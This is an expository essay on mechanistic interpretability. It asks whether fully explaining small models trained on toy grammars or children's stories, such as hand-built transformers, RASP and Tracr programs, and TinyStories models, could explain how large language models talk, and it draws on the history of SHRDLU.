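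A claim that a small model's mechanism carries over to a larger model is incomplete until someone specifies how the two mechanisms correspond. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five respects in which parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights. He regards doing the same job as the minimum. Parts can match in some of the other respects and differ in the rest. In a family of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, for example, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at nearly the same time in training but in varying places in the network.

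Trott considers the objection that automated methods might soon explain each new model directly, so nobody would need to generalise. He replies that people would still need a way to describe how the models resemble one another and differ. That seems right, but small models would then no longer stand in for GPT-4 and would be useful mainly for working out what to look for.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

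AI researchers have tried once before to get from a toy conversational program to a general one. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970 as his doctoral work. A person typed to the program in ordinary English, and it controlled a simulated robot arm on a screen, above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box.

*SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces part of Winograd's demonstration with comments from a 1993 book by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Winograd tells the program to pick up a big red block, and it answers "OK." The block has a green cube on it, which Winograd hasn't mentioned, so the arm first moves the cube elsewhere. He then tells it to grasp the pyramid. There are several on the table, and SHRDLU replies, "I don't understand which pyramid you mean."

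Later in the demonstration, Winograd tells the program to find a block taller than the one the arm is holding and put "it" into the box, and the program states which block it takes "it" to mean. He defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then asks for one, and the program builds it. He can also ask why it made a move. The program gives the move's purpose, and if he keeps asking why, it gives the purpose behind that, until it answers that he asked it to.

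Winograd had written down everything the program needed to do this. *WINOGRAD'S SHRDLU*, a summary of the program's structure, lists a dictionary with separate parts for each word's grammatical features and meanings, a set of rules about how blocks behave on a table, and a system for drawing deductions. Given the first command, the program parses the sentence, searches its list of objects for a big red block, and sets the goal of lifting it. One rule requires the top of a block to be clear before the arm lifts it, so the program adds the smaller goal of moving the green cube, which requires a free space. The program keeps a record of these goals and answers "why" by reading the record backwards.

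SHRDLU made a great impression because its answers depended on what was on the table, whereas ELIZA had only rearranged its users' words. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called a domain like SHRDLU's tabletop a micro-world. They knew that micro-worlds were fictions, and conceded around 1970 that almost any statement about one would be false of the real world. They still planned to build a collection of them, hoping that researchers could make each one more realistic and eventually combine them.

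Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and the best-known critic of AI at the time, argued in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do* that this could not work. He said that a micro-world is not a small world, because the worlds people speak of, such as the world of business or of the theatre, are variations on everyday life rather than self-contained sets of facts that add up to it. In his view, nobody can make sense of these worlds without already knowing a good deal about what people want and how they normally behave.

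Winograd could tell SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it would then correctly answer whether he owned anything in the box. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, objected that the program only attached a label to certain blocks and did not understand what owning something is. Dreyfus added that to supply this understanding, a programmer would have to bring in buying, lending, stealing and promising, and then whatever those depend on, with no natural place to stop. In Batterman and Rice's later terms, Dreyfus was claiming that the details a micro-world omits are the ones that matter.

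Winograd came to agree with much of this. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, he argued that a programmer cannot write out in full the background against which people understand one another. In their example, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, but the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true by the dictionary definition of "water" but useless to someone who is thirsty. In a 1991 interview, Winograd said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue line by line, and that a question outside it had only some chance of getting an answer, depending on how closely it resembled one in the dialogue.

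### How far the precedent applies

SHRDLU is a close and rather discouraging precedent for a hand-built talker. It meets, or nearly meets, the first three of the five premises: a person wrote it, it talks about a small world in a restricted form of English, and its author could explain every part. Half a century later, it still doesn't explain how GPT-4 talks, because there is no evidence that gradient descent produces a dictionary and a list of rules about blocks.

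Small trained models are easier to enlarge than micro-worlds. Winograd could enlarge SHRDLU's world only by writing more rules, and each new rule had to fit with all the old ones. Karpathy can enlarge microgpt by changing a few settings, supplying more text and running the same program again. Dreyfus was mainly criticizing attempts to write down everyday understanding as explicit facts, and nobody did that for GPT-4. So the failure of micro-worlds is no reason to think that small transformers can't be scaled up, and they already have been.

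An explanation of a small model may not apply to a larger one. Their shared architecture and training method are a fair reason to expect similar mechanisms, and a better reason than there ever was with SHRDLU. But closely related systems can still work differently, as mice and rats sometimes do.

The narrowness that worried Dreyfus could also return in another form. Suppose a small model learns a synthetic language in which the subject always comes directly before its verb. To choose between "is" and "are", the model needs only a head that attends to the previous token. A researcher could explain this completely and correctly, and might even find the same kind of head in a large model. But the explanation would fail on "the keys to the cabinet are", because the token before the verb is singular and the subject is four tokens back. The large model must have some other way of finding the subject.

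## Machines that speak a synthetic language

The second premise is that a machine which speaks a toy language talks in the relevant sense. A language in which each word depended only on the word before it would be a poor test of this premise, because a table of word pairs could speak it perfectly. English is harder because a phrase like "to the cabinet" can contain further phrases. A very small synthetic language can have this nesting too, and its designer can calculate the best that any machine could do at speaking it.

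### A language with three rules

Take a language with four words, a, b, c and d. A writer starts each sentence from the symbol S and keeps replacing S, picking one of three rules at random each time, until no S remains:

- S → a S b, with probability 0.3
- S → c S d, with probability 0.3
- S → nothing, with probability 0.4

Applying the first rule, then the second, then the third gives "a S b", "a c S d b" and finally "a c d b". The words a and c work like opening brackets, and b and d are their closing brackets.

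These rules form a probabilistic context-free grammar. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) defines such a grammar as a finite set of words, a finite set of symbols to replace, a starting symbol, a finite set of rules that each replace one symbol, and probabilities for the rules that sum to one for each symbol. The grammar is context-free because a rule can replace its symbol regardless of what is next to it.

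Suppose the sentence so far is "a c". The next token is a or c with probability 0.3 each, or d with probability 0.4. It cannot be b, because the c is still open. The uncertainty of this choice, in bits, is

H = −(0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 1.57,

where a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. The writer faces an equally uncertain choice at the start of a sentence and after every opening token. Once the first closing token appears, there are no choices left. After "a c d" only b can follow, and after that the sentence must end.

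An average sentence has 1.5 opening tokens, 1.5 closing tokens and one end token, or 4 tokens in all. The writer makes 2.5 choices along the way, one for each opening token and one to stop opening. The lowest possible average loss is therefore

2.5 × 1.57 / 4 ≈ 0.98 bits per token.

That is 0.68 in natural-log units, which Karpathy's figures for microgpt also use. No machine can do better in the long run, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the writer's random choices.

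A table of word pairs does much worse. It predicts the first half of a sentence as well as possible, since the latest opening token determines which closing token can come next. In the second half it uses only the latest b or d, and the next token could be b, d or the end, again with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table's loss is therefore 1.57 bits on every token. On Karpathy's list of first names, a transformer barely improved on a pair table, but in this language a machine that keeps track of the whole sentence can cut the loss by more than a third.

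The following Python function does so, and reaches the floor of 0.98 bits:

```python
def next_token(text):
    owed = []                          # closing tokens still to come
    for t in text:
        if t == "a": owed.append("b")
        elif t == "c": owed.append("d")
        else: owed.pop()
    last = owed[-1] if owed else "end"
    if "b" in text or "d" in text:     # closing has begun
        return {last: 1.0}
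    return {"a": 0.3, "c": 0.3, last: 0.4}
```

For every opening token, the function adds the matching closing token to the end of a list, and for every closing token it removes the last item. The item then at the end of the list is the only closing token that can come next. This is the kind of program Bushnaq asked for, written without an optimiser and with a purpose for every line, but it handles a language of only four words. It also stops with an error if a text begins with the closing token b, because the list has no item to remove.

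### What a transformer must compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no list that grows and shrinks. It can still find the right opening token by working out the depth, which is the number of opening tokens so far minus the number of closing tokens. For the text "a c d", the calculation goes like this:

| Token | a | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
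| Depth (average × number of tokens) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A head in the first layer attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages their values, and the MLP block turns the average into a depth. A head in the second layer then attends to the opening token that had the same depth when it appeared. The current depth is 1, the same as at a, so the head copies a, and the output weights give b a high score. At depth 0 there is nothing to copy, so the sentence can end. Another head checks whether the text already contains a b or d, because the probabilities change once closing has begun.

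Depth identifies the right token here because no two opening tokens in a sentence have the same depth. Researchers more often study the Dyck languages, which consist of correctly matched brackets of one or more types. In a Dyck sentence, new brackets can open after old ones close, as in "( ) [ ]", so several opening brackets may have the same depth and the head must choose the most recent of them.

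### Setting the weights by hand

Theia Vogel spent an evening choosing every weight of a transformer to understand attention better, and explains the model in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*. The model's language is the endless sequence aabaabaab. The network has one attention head, no MLP block, a context of five tokens and vectors of eight numbers. Five of the eight numbers encode the position, two encode the token, and one is free for the result.

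The head attends equally to the current token and the previous one, with a value of 1 for a and −1 for b. The output weights predict b when these values average to 1, as they do for two a's, and a when they average to 0, as they do for a mixed pair. The network got all 27 of Vogel's test predictions right. Only 26 of its 344 weights are nonzero, and Vogel can explain each of them.

This machine doesn't need depth, and a table of what follows each pair of tokens would work just as well. The transformer uses about 4,000 arithmetic operations per token to apply a rule that Vogel wrote in eight machine instructions. Vogel wonders whether models of natural language could also be a thousand times more efficient, and offers ten dollars to the first person who works out how to train such a model.

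Choosing weights one at a time soon becomes tedious, so researchers have made a programming language for it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations correspond to parts of a transformer: "select" determines which positions attend to which, "aggregate" averages the values found there, and any calculation on a single position corresponds to an MLP block. The number of steps that depend on one another indicates how many layers a transformer needs. In a slightly informal RASP, with positions counted from 0, the search for the matching opening token takes four lines:

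```
sign    = +1 for a or c, -1 for b or d
depth   = aggregate(select(indices, indices, <=), sign) * (indices + 1)
opened  = depth for a or c, none for b or d
partner = aggregate(select(opened, depth, ==), tokens)
```

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains how to treat a RASP program as a language model. Each position may use only earlier positions, and the last output token is the predicted next token.

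*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that converts RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. The compiler traces how a program's operations depend on one another, works out which values each can take, turns each operation into an attention head or an MLP block, and assigns these to layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the network's vectors, so anyone can read off its value at any stage. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and for "x a c x" the compiled network produces 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Another compiled program checks whether brackets match.

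A RASP program produces a definite answer at each position, whereas a language model produces probabilities. A compiled network could find the token that closes the sentence's latest bracket, but someone would have to add a step to assign that token a probability such as 0.4. Lindner and colleagues think researchers will probably never compile a full language model. They made Tracr to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings are known, and people have since built collections of programs for this purpose. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists a collection of 86 programs and another of 121 programs that GPT-4 wrote.

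Hand-built transformers prove that a transformer can speak such a language, but trained ones might do it differently. In one Tracr experiment, training meant only to compress a human-designed network also changed the design. Compiled networks use far more dimensions than they need, so the researchers used gradient descent to train a single matrix that compressed a sorting network's vectors into fewer dimensions. They kept all the other weights fixed and penalised any departure from the original's results at each layer. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer matched the original's closely (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). It apparently stored each token's destination as the size of one number, whereas the original had a separate slot for each possible destination.

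*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives a much more general and exact construction for parsing context-free languages with transformers that run their layers repeatedly. It leaves open how well transformers can learn such solutions through training.

### Training a model and then looking inside

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers on much harder synthetic languages. Their seven grammars each have seven levels. Each symbol at one level turns into two or three symbols at the next, and the lowest level consists of tokens, so a sentence can be as long as 3⁶ = 729 tokens. The five hard grammars have only three symbols at each level below the top, while the two easy ones have as many as 81, which makes them less ambiguous.

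These languages are harder than matching brackets because they are ambiguous. In one of the grammars, the tokens "3 3 1" can form a complete unit of one type, or "3 3" can be a unit of another type and the 1 can begin the next unit. A reader often cannot tell which until much later. The usual solution is dynamic programming, which works out which units each short stretch of text could be, stores the results and combines them. For example, a rule might turn A into B C. If one stretch could be a B and the stretch right after it could be a C, the two together could be an A. Repeating this for longer and longer stretches shows whether the whole text could be a sentence.

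The models used the design of GPT-2 small, an earlier relative of GPT-4, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They were trained on 4.9 billion tokens of newly generated sentences. The hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ sentences, so a model could not succeed by memorising them. The models could usually complete a new sentence from its first 50 tokens without breaking a rule.

Because the researchers knew the true probabilities, they could measure how far each model was from perfect. On the hardest grammar, the original GPT-2 design exceeded the lowest possible loss by about 0.0046 per token. A version whose attention also uses the distance between tokens exceeded it by only 0.0004. Both gaps are tiny, since a typical sentence of this grammar has about 250 tokens and 268 bits of uncertainty, or roughly one bit per token.

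To find out how the models did it, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple formula, in this case a weighted sum, trained to read information out of a network's internal vectors. They used these probes to identify which symbol at each level of the grammar had produced a given token. The models' training data contained only the tokens, not these symbols. On the hardest grammar, probes on the better version were right between 93% and 100% of the time, depending on the level, compared with between 45% and 71% for probes on an untrained network. The information about a unit was also in a useful place, at or right beside the unit's last token.

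The attention patterns also fit dynamic programming. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of distance, heads at the end of one unit tended to attend to the end of the neighbouring unit, where a dynamic programming algorithm would have to look up a stored answer to combine two stretches. The researchers call this strong evidence that the models largely imitate dynamic programming, but they concede that there are exponentially many ways to carry it out and that they could not identify which one a model uses.

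The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Another of their results makes the attention patterns harder to interpret. They trained a version in which every head takes a plain average over a fixed number of recent tokens, whatever those tokens are, so no head can single out the ends of units. Yet probes found the grammar's symbols in this version just as accurately, and its loss on the hardest grammar was closer to the floor than that of the original GPT-2 design. The version with distance-based attention still did best, so attending to the ends of units may well help, but it can't be necessary for representing the structure of a sentence.

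Later work examines how this ability develops. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) argues that transformers learn in stages to carry out the inside-outside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that computes the probabilities a language model needs. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) finds that small transformers, unlike children, learn all the parts of a grammar in parallel.

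For simpler languages, researchers can now extract a program from the model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite an ordinary trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program. This program is very large because its size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove every part they can without changing the model's predictions. They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices with simple operations such as "attend to the same token". They accept a program if its predictions match the model's at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

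This method recovered short bracket-counting programs from models trained on Dyck languages with limited depth. The programs are much like what a person would write, so gradient descent does sometimes arrive at a human design. Researchers have also found a bracket-counting circuit in models trained to have mostly zero weights. But the method worked mainly on models that could handle longer inputs than they had trained on. It failed on models that couldn't, and Huang and colleagues suspect that those models use a more tangled mechanism that no short program describes.

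Trained models can also learn abilities that a grammar's rules don't contain. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced 15% of the tokens at the beginning of a sentence with random ones, models trained on clean text produced a correct continuation only about 30% of the time. Training on text containing mistakes raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of mistake, as long as the model was limited to its most probable tokens. When it sampled more freely, it followed a faulty beginning with more faults and a correct beginning with mostly correct text. A complete explanation of these models would also have to explain how they switch between correct and faulty text.

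### Training a model that converts to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict a transformer to operations that translate directly into Python, so that training produces a readable program. Each piece of information has its own named variable. An attention head compares one variable at the current position with one at other positions and usually copies a value from the nearest match, although some heads count matches instead. An MLP block is a lookup table. Because gradient descent needs quantities it can change gradually, the network starts training with a blend of all the possible choices, which slowly sharpens until a single choice remains in each place.

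On sequences of up to 16 brackets, the resulting programs identified whether the text so far was valid with 99.3% accuracy for one type of bracket and 99.1% for two. But their code was unlike what a person would have written. A program for sorting up to eight tokens ran to about 300 lines and used rough heuristics. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. The programs also got worse on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting they scored more than 50 percentage points below ordinary transformers. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training, since a person could write a perfect program for many of the tasks within the same restrictions.

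The accuracy figures somewhat overstate how well these programs perform. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such programs and counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right. Accuracy then fell from 99.35% to 95.75% on a task with two types of bracket, and from 83% to 16% on a task that ranks values by how often they occur.

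Even a perfect test score did not guarantee a correct program. One program, which counted how many times each value occurs in its input, got every test sequence right but output six when given seven copies of the number 4. Its code had counted to seven, but no training example had required the answer "seven", so the program could not output it. After the researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained, five new models gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Checking every input proved these models correct within those limits, which was possible only because the limits are so narrow.

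Reading the code helped to diagnose this error but was less useful for the ranking task. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program produced 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a step that correctly counted four 4s. The learned weights for that count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4. They could see how the weights affected this answer but did not recover the program's general method of ranking. The program is Python code that still contains unexplained numbers, which falls short of what Bushnaq wanted.

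### Explanations that fail on new sentences

A simple account of a trained network can look correct until someone tries it on unfamiliar input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this using two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, trained on a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The first layer computed the depth and the second attended to the most recent unmatched bracket, roughly as a person would design it. After training on 200,000 sentences, the models closed distant brackets almost perfectly, even in sentences whose pattern of opening and closing was new. When the nesting was deeper than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

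The researchers then simplified the second layer using methods common in interpretability research. In one experiment they reduced the vectors that determine attention to their four most important dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but often differed on new patterns, which the original still got right. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would therefore have underestimated the original model.

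The simplified vectors seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. The four-word language shows how this loss can go unnoticed. One might claim that the second head picks the latest opening token whose depth has the same parity as the current depth. For sentences with one or two opening tokens, this always gives the right closing token (leaving aside how the model knows when to stop). But after "a c c d d" the current depth is 1, and the latest opening token with an odd depth is the second c, at depth 3. Under this claim, the next token would be d, but the correct token is b. Only about a fifth of sentences have three or more opening tokens, so a test set of short sentences would not reveal the error.

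Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Since the second head puts almost all its attention on one token, the researchers replaced its attention with a strict choice of the highest-scoring token. This matched the original on familiar and new patterns but did slightly better with deeper nesting. When the nesting gets deep, the real head spreads some of its attention over other tokens, which sometimes leads to the wrong answer even if the highest-scoring token is the right one. Describing the head as one that "finds the matching bracket" would therefore wrongly predict correct answers in some of these cases.

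Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in slightly larger models that had learned to predict Java code one character at a time. Simplified versions matched the original models less well on other programming languages than on Java, especially when the next character closed a bracket or belonged to a name that had appeared earlier. The third premise, that people can explain the toy machine completely, holds only if the explanation passes tests like these. Such tests are easy to set up with a synthetic language, because its designer can generate any number of unusual sentences and knows the right answer to each.

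### What English has and these languages lack

That advantage disappears with English, because nobody has a complete list of its rules. Grammar itself may not be the main difficulty. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network of about 100,000 parameters can learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences. They considered this grammar too easy for their purposes because its sentences average only 28 tokens and have little local ambiguity. But such a grammar only summarizes the sentences it was derived from, and it permits some that no English speaker would say and excludes some that English speakers do say. *Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) raises broader doubts about whether machines that learn artificial grammars can reveal much about the human capacity for language.

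Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on English text. The constant *c* in OpenAI's curve is only an estimate of it. For the four-word language, the lowest possible loss is known to be 0.98 bits, so if a program has a loss of 1.2 bits, 0.22 of them are due to flaws in the program. Someone who wrote a program for English could compare its loss with that of other models, but couldn't tell how much was left to explain.

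English also depends on an enormous number of particular facts, most of which come up rarely. Allen-Zhu and Li took one step towards a realistic vocabulary by replacing each of three basic tokens with a class of words, using 300 words in total. The models learned the classes and gave similar codes to words in the same class. But the generator picked each word independently of the others, as if any noun could go wherever a noun fits. In English, "Paris" and "Lyon" are both French cities, but only "Paris" correctly completes "The capital of France is". Grammar doesn't determine which city is correct, so a machine has to store that fact, along with millions of others that may appear only once or twice in its training text.

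Finally, the sentence "a c d b" isn't about anything. It can be well or badly formed, but it can't be true or false, and nobody could use it to ask for something or mislead anyone. The ten-line program talks perfectly if talking only means continuing a text as its writers would, because it assigns the right probability to every token, which no model can do for English. But it doesn't talk by the standard of Winograd's SHRDLU, whose answers depended on what was on its table.

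## Small models trained on children's stories

A model that writes simple stories in English comes closer to what people mean by talking than a program that closes brackets. Its sentences are about people and objects, and a later sentence can contradict an earlier one. Until 2023, small language models were bad at writing such stories. GPT-2 small, with about 125 million parameters, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. One possible explanation was that English is too complicated for a network of that size. Another was that ordinary training text covers so many subjects that a small network uses up its parameters on scattered facts and never learns to tell a story. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) tested the second explanation by training even smaller models on text that requires very little knowledge.

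### How Eldan and Li made and graded the stories

The TinyStories paper used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories containing only words that a typical three-year-old would understand. A model given the same prompt a million times writes much the same story each time, so each prompt required a verb, a noun and an adjective chosen at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words. Many prompts also required a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house, where thunder later brings the roof down on the decorations.

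Eldan and Li then trained transformers with roughly 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories. The models had one to twelve layers and a width (the number of entries in each vector) of 64 to 1,024. To grade a model, they gave it about 50 story openings and had it write ten endings for each. GPT-4 marked every ending out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening, as if a student had written it. They trained a second set of models on stories with instructions, such as a summary or a list of words to include, and GPT-4 graded how well those models followed instructions.

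| Width | Layers | Loss | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 2.02 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| 128 | 2 | 1.92 | 6.43 | 4.75 | 5.23 |
| 128 | 12 | 1.62 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
| 768 | 1 | 1.54 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 768 | 2 | 1.31 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 768 | 8 | 1.18 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
| GPT-2 large | | | 6.43 | 6.04 | |
| GPT-4 | | | 8.75 | 9.93 | 9.31 |

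The best small models almost matched GPT-4 in grammar and came close in consistency, but were more than a point behind in creativity. They easily beat GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters. GPT-2 had not trained on children's stories, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it supports the idea that breadth had been the problem.

GPT-4's grades for individual endings are not very reliable. In one opening, a girl named Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger notices that she is stuck. A one-layer model continued, "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy." GPT-4 gave this ending 7 out of 10 for consistency, but gave only 4 to a two-layer model's ending, in which Lucy climbs back down the fallen ladder. The averages are more reliable because they cover about 500 endings per model.

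### Grammar before plot

Grammar improves first as the models grow. At a width of 128, going from two layers to twelve raised the grammar score by 0.8 points and the consistency score by 2.5. Eldan and Li also found that knowledge of facts seemed to depend more on width, and keeping track of the story more on the number of layers. Their wide one-layer model correctly sent a tired character to bed, but it also had a mother say that people in France speak Spanish. It failed every test of keeping track. In one, a girl introduced herself as Jane and asked two children their names, and the model had Jack reply that he was Jane. The narrowest model, with eight layers, got no facts right but stayed consistent with the story several times. The evidence on width and depth comes from nine factual prompts and six about keeping track, so it is only suggestive.

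The number of layers plausibly matters because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The bracket-matching transformer needed two layers because its second attention head used the nesting depth that the first layer had worked out. Following a story often requires similar steps, such as working out who "she" is before looking up what she has in her bag.

A commenter on Bushnaq's LessWrong note generated stories with the published models. In one story from the one-layer model, a boy named Caleb is eating an onion in the garden when "Caleb appeared with a magical lake." The boy then offers to help Caleb find his way home, although they are the same person. Most of the sentences are grammatical, but the model doesn't seem to keep the story consistent from one paragraph to the next.

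The two-layer model did better. In one of its stories, a lazy bear invites a bird to explore a mountain, and the bird replies, "Yes, but first let me seat in my big tree." They go straight to the mountain anyway, and at the end the bear, not the bird, goes home to his big tree. Another commenter, a parent, could imagine a rather small child telling a story like this, but no child telling one as badly as the one-layer model.

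Premise 2 is more plausible here than it was for bracket languages. Even the two-layer model talks, in a recognisable sense, about things that happen to characters, so someone who wanted to explain a talking machine could reasonably choose a model of this kind.

### Would it be worth explaining one?

The thread was divided about this. Some commenters thought simple rules plus a lot of memorisation could predict TinyStories well. They expected a full account of the one-layer model to consist of word pairs, word triples and slightly more complicated variants, with no steps of reasoning. One of them wondered whether fully understanding the model would reveal anything about GPT-4.

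Others replied that understanding how any of these models works would be a big advance, even if the explanation was Python code with a pile of lookup tables. They added that the models might well be a bunch of heuristics, but GPT-4 and human minds might be too. The commenter who had generated the stories was doubtful at first, but by the end of the morning thought that fully understanding one of the models would be a decent research project.

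In Eldan and Li's paper, the wide one-layer model had a loss of 1.54, compared with 1.18 for an eight-layer model of the same width. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.7 and 3.3 equally likely tokens, respectively. The doubters got one fact wrong when they took the one-layer model to be among the best in the paper, which would have meant that depth hardly mattered.

A one-layer model can also do more than apply rules of the form "this earlier word and the current word make that next word likely". Suppose Ann and Ben support opposing teams, and the only texts are "Ann win so smiles", "Ann loss so cries", "Ben win so cries" and "Ben loss so smiles", where the second word is the result for Ann's team. At "so", the name alone or the result alone leaves both next words equally likely, so adding up separate rules about single earlier words cannot solve the problem. Two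 attention heads in one layer can. The first head attends to "Ben" if that name is present, and then adds nothing to the prediction. Otherwise it attends to the result and predicts "smiles" for a win and "cries" for a loss. The second head adds nothing if "Ann" is present, and otherwise makes the opposite predictions. This works because a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends strongly to the name has almost no attention left for the result. A table could solve the problem only if each entry included both the name and the result.

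### Evidence for simple rules

The doubters were right that word-pair rules play a large part. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out on paper what the weights of a transformer without MLP blocks look like early in training. Every set of weights turns out to be a combination of three statistics of the training text. The first is how often one word directly follows another, as "flew" follows "bird". The second is how interchangeable two words are, such as "car" and "truck", judging by the words that come before them. The third is how often one word appears anywhere earlier in a text that contains the other. For the output weights, the formula is simply

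W ≈ s·η·B, where B(i, j) = p(i) · [p(j after i) − 1/V].

Here *s* is the number of training steps, *η* the step size, *p(i)* the frequency of word *i*, and *V* the size of the vocabulary. The error is at most 3(sη)², which is small early in training. So at first the network stores a table of word pairs, weighted by how common the first word is. When Im and colleagues trained such transformers on TinyStories, the weights still resembled the formulas after the early stage. But the mathematics implies that all layers start out alike, so it cannot explain how they later come to differ, and those differences are presumably why depth helps.

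Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, read word-pair rules directly from trained one-layer models. They used a variant of the MLP block that let them calculate, from the weights alone, how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In a model trained on TinyStories, the strongest of about 10 million token pairs links the start of a story to "once". About four-fifths of the top hundred pairs just join pieces of words, such as "prov" and "ided", and others link "ran" or "decided" to "to". The calculation leaves out attention, so it covers only part of what the model does.

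"Once" comes first because TinyStories is so repetitive. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, and such repetition makes simple rules look good. They built a replacement, SimpleStories, with about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories from prompts that each specified a theme, a topic, a style, a narrative device, and the part of speech and first letter of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the stories. Every story also has labels, so researchers can check whether a model represents what a story is about.

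Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters on the new stories, and GPT-4o-mini graded the largest above the published model TinyStories-33M on all four measures. They also warn about comparing sizes, because TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when the codes for its 50,257 tokens are included. Their own models use only 4,096 tokens, and much of the improvement came from this smaller vocabulary.

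### How many predictions simple rules can match

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a larger model, a 160-million-parameter transformer, on TinyStories and compared its predictions with those of such rules, based on counts from the same stories. Each rule takes up to the last seven tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up what follows exactly those words, and another looks up what follows "the", any word, and "dog". Each rule turns its counts into probabilities the same way the table of letter pairs does.

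For each prediction, Nguyen picked whichever of the 378 rules came closest to the transformer's probabilities, then checked whether the rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same next token. They did 79% of the time. With a single token of context, they matched only 30% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the best rules matched the model's top token 68% of the time.

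Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer. A program would have to choose without seeing it, so it wouldn't necessarily match the model 79% of the time. When Nguyen instead used a fixed method, looking up the longest run of recent tokens that occurs in the training text, agreement fell to 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. He calls his result a description of the model's predictions rather than an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit in a given case.

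A larger set of rules is also more likely to include one that agrees with the model's top prediction. If the set had one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own word, some rule would agree every time. Nguyen guarded against this by comparing whole sets of probabilities as well as top predictions. The average gap between the best rule and the model shrank as he allowed more context, from 0.74 with one token to 0.27 with seven. The larger set of rules therefore did describe the model better, but on average the best rule still put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong tokens.

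The remaining 21% of predictions could be disproportionately important. Nguyen's test stories had about 220 tokens each, so the best rule and the model disagreed about 46 times per story. Most words in a children's story are easy to guess, but the plot may depend on a few that are not. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, a girl likes cats and dogs, but her mother refuses to let her have a dog. A four-layer model continued the story by having her ask "her dad for a cat". The seven words before "cat" are "instead she asked her dad for a", which don't mention cats, dogs or the refusal. A program that sees only the previous seven words could predict nearly all of this sentence correctly and still have the girl ask for a dog.

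The leftover predictions might instead be mostly noise. Nguyen trained five models that differed only in the order of their training data, and found that the predictions on which they agreed tended to lie close to some rule. It therefore seems unlikely that all five models share a skill that no rule describes. But he gave the models only seven tokens of context in this experiment, so their predictions couldn't depend on anything earlier in the story.

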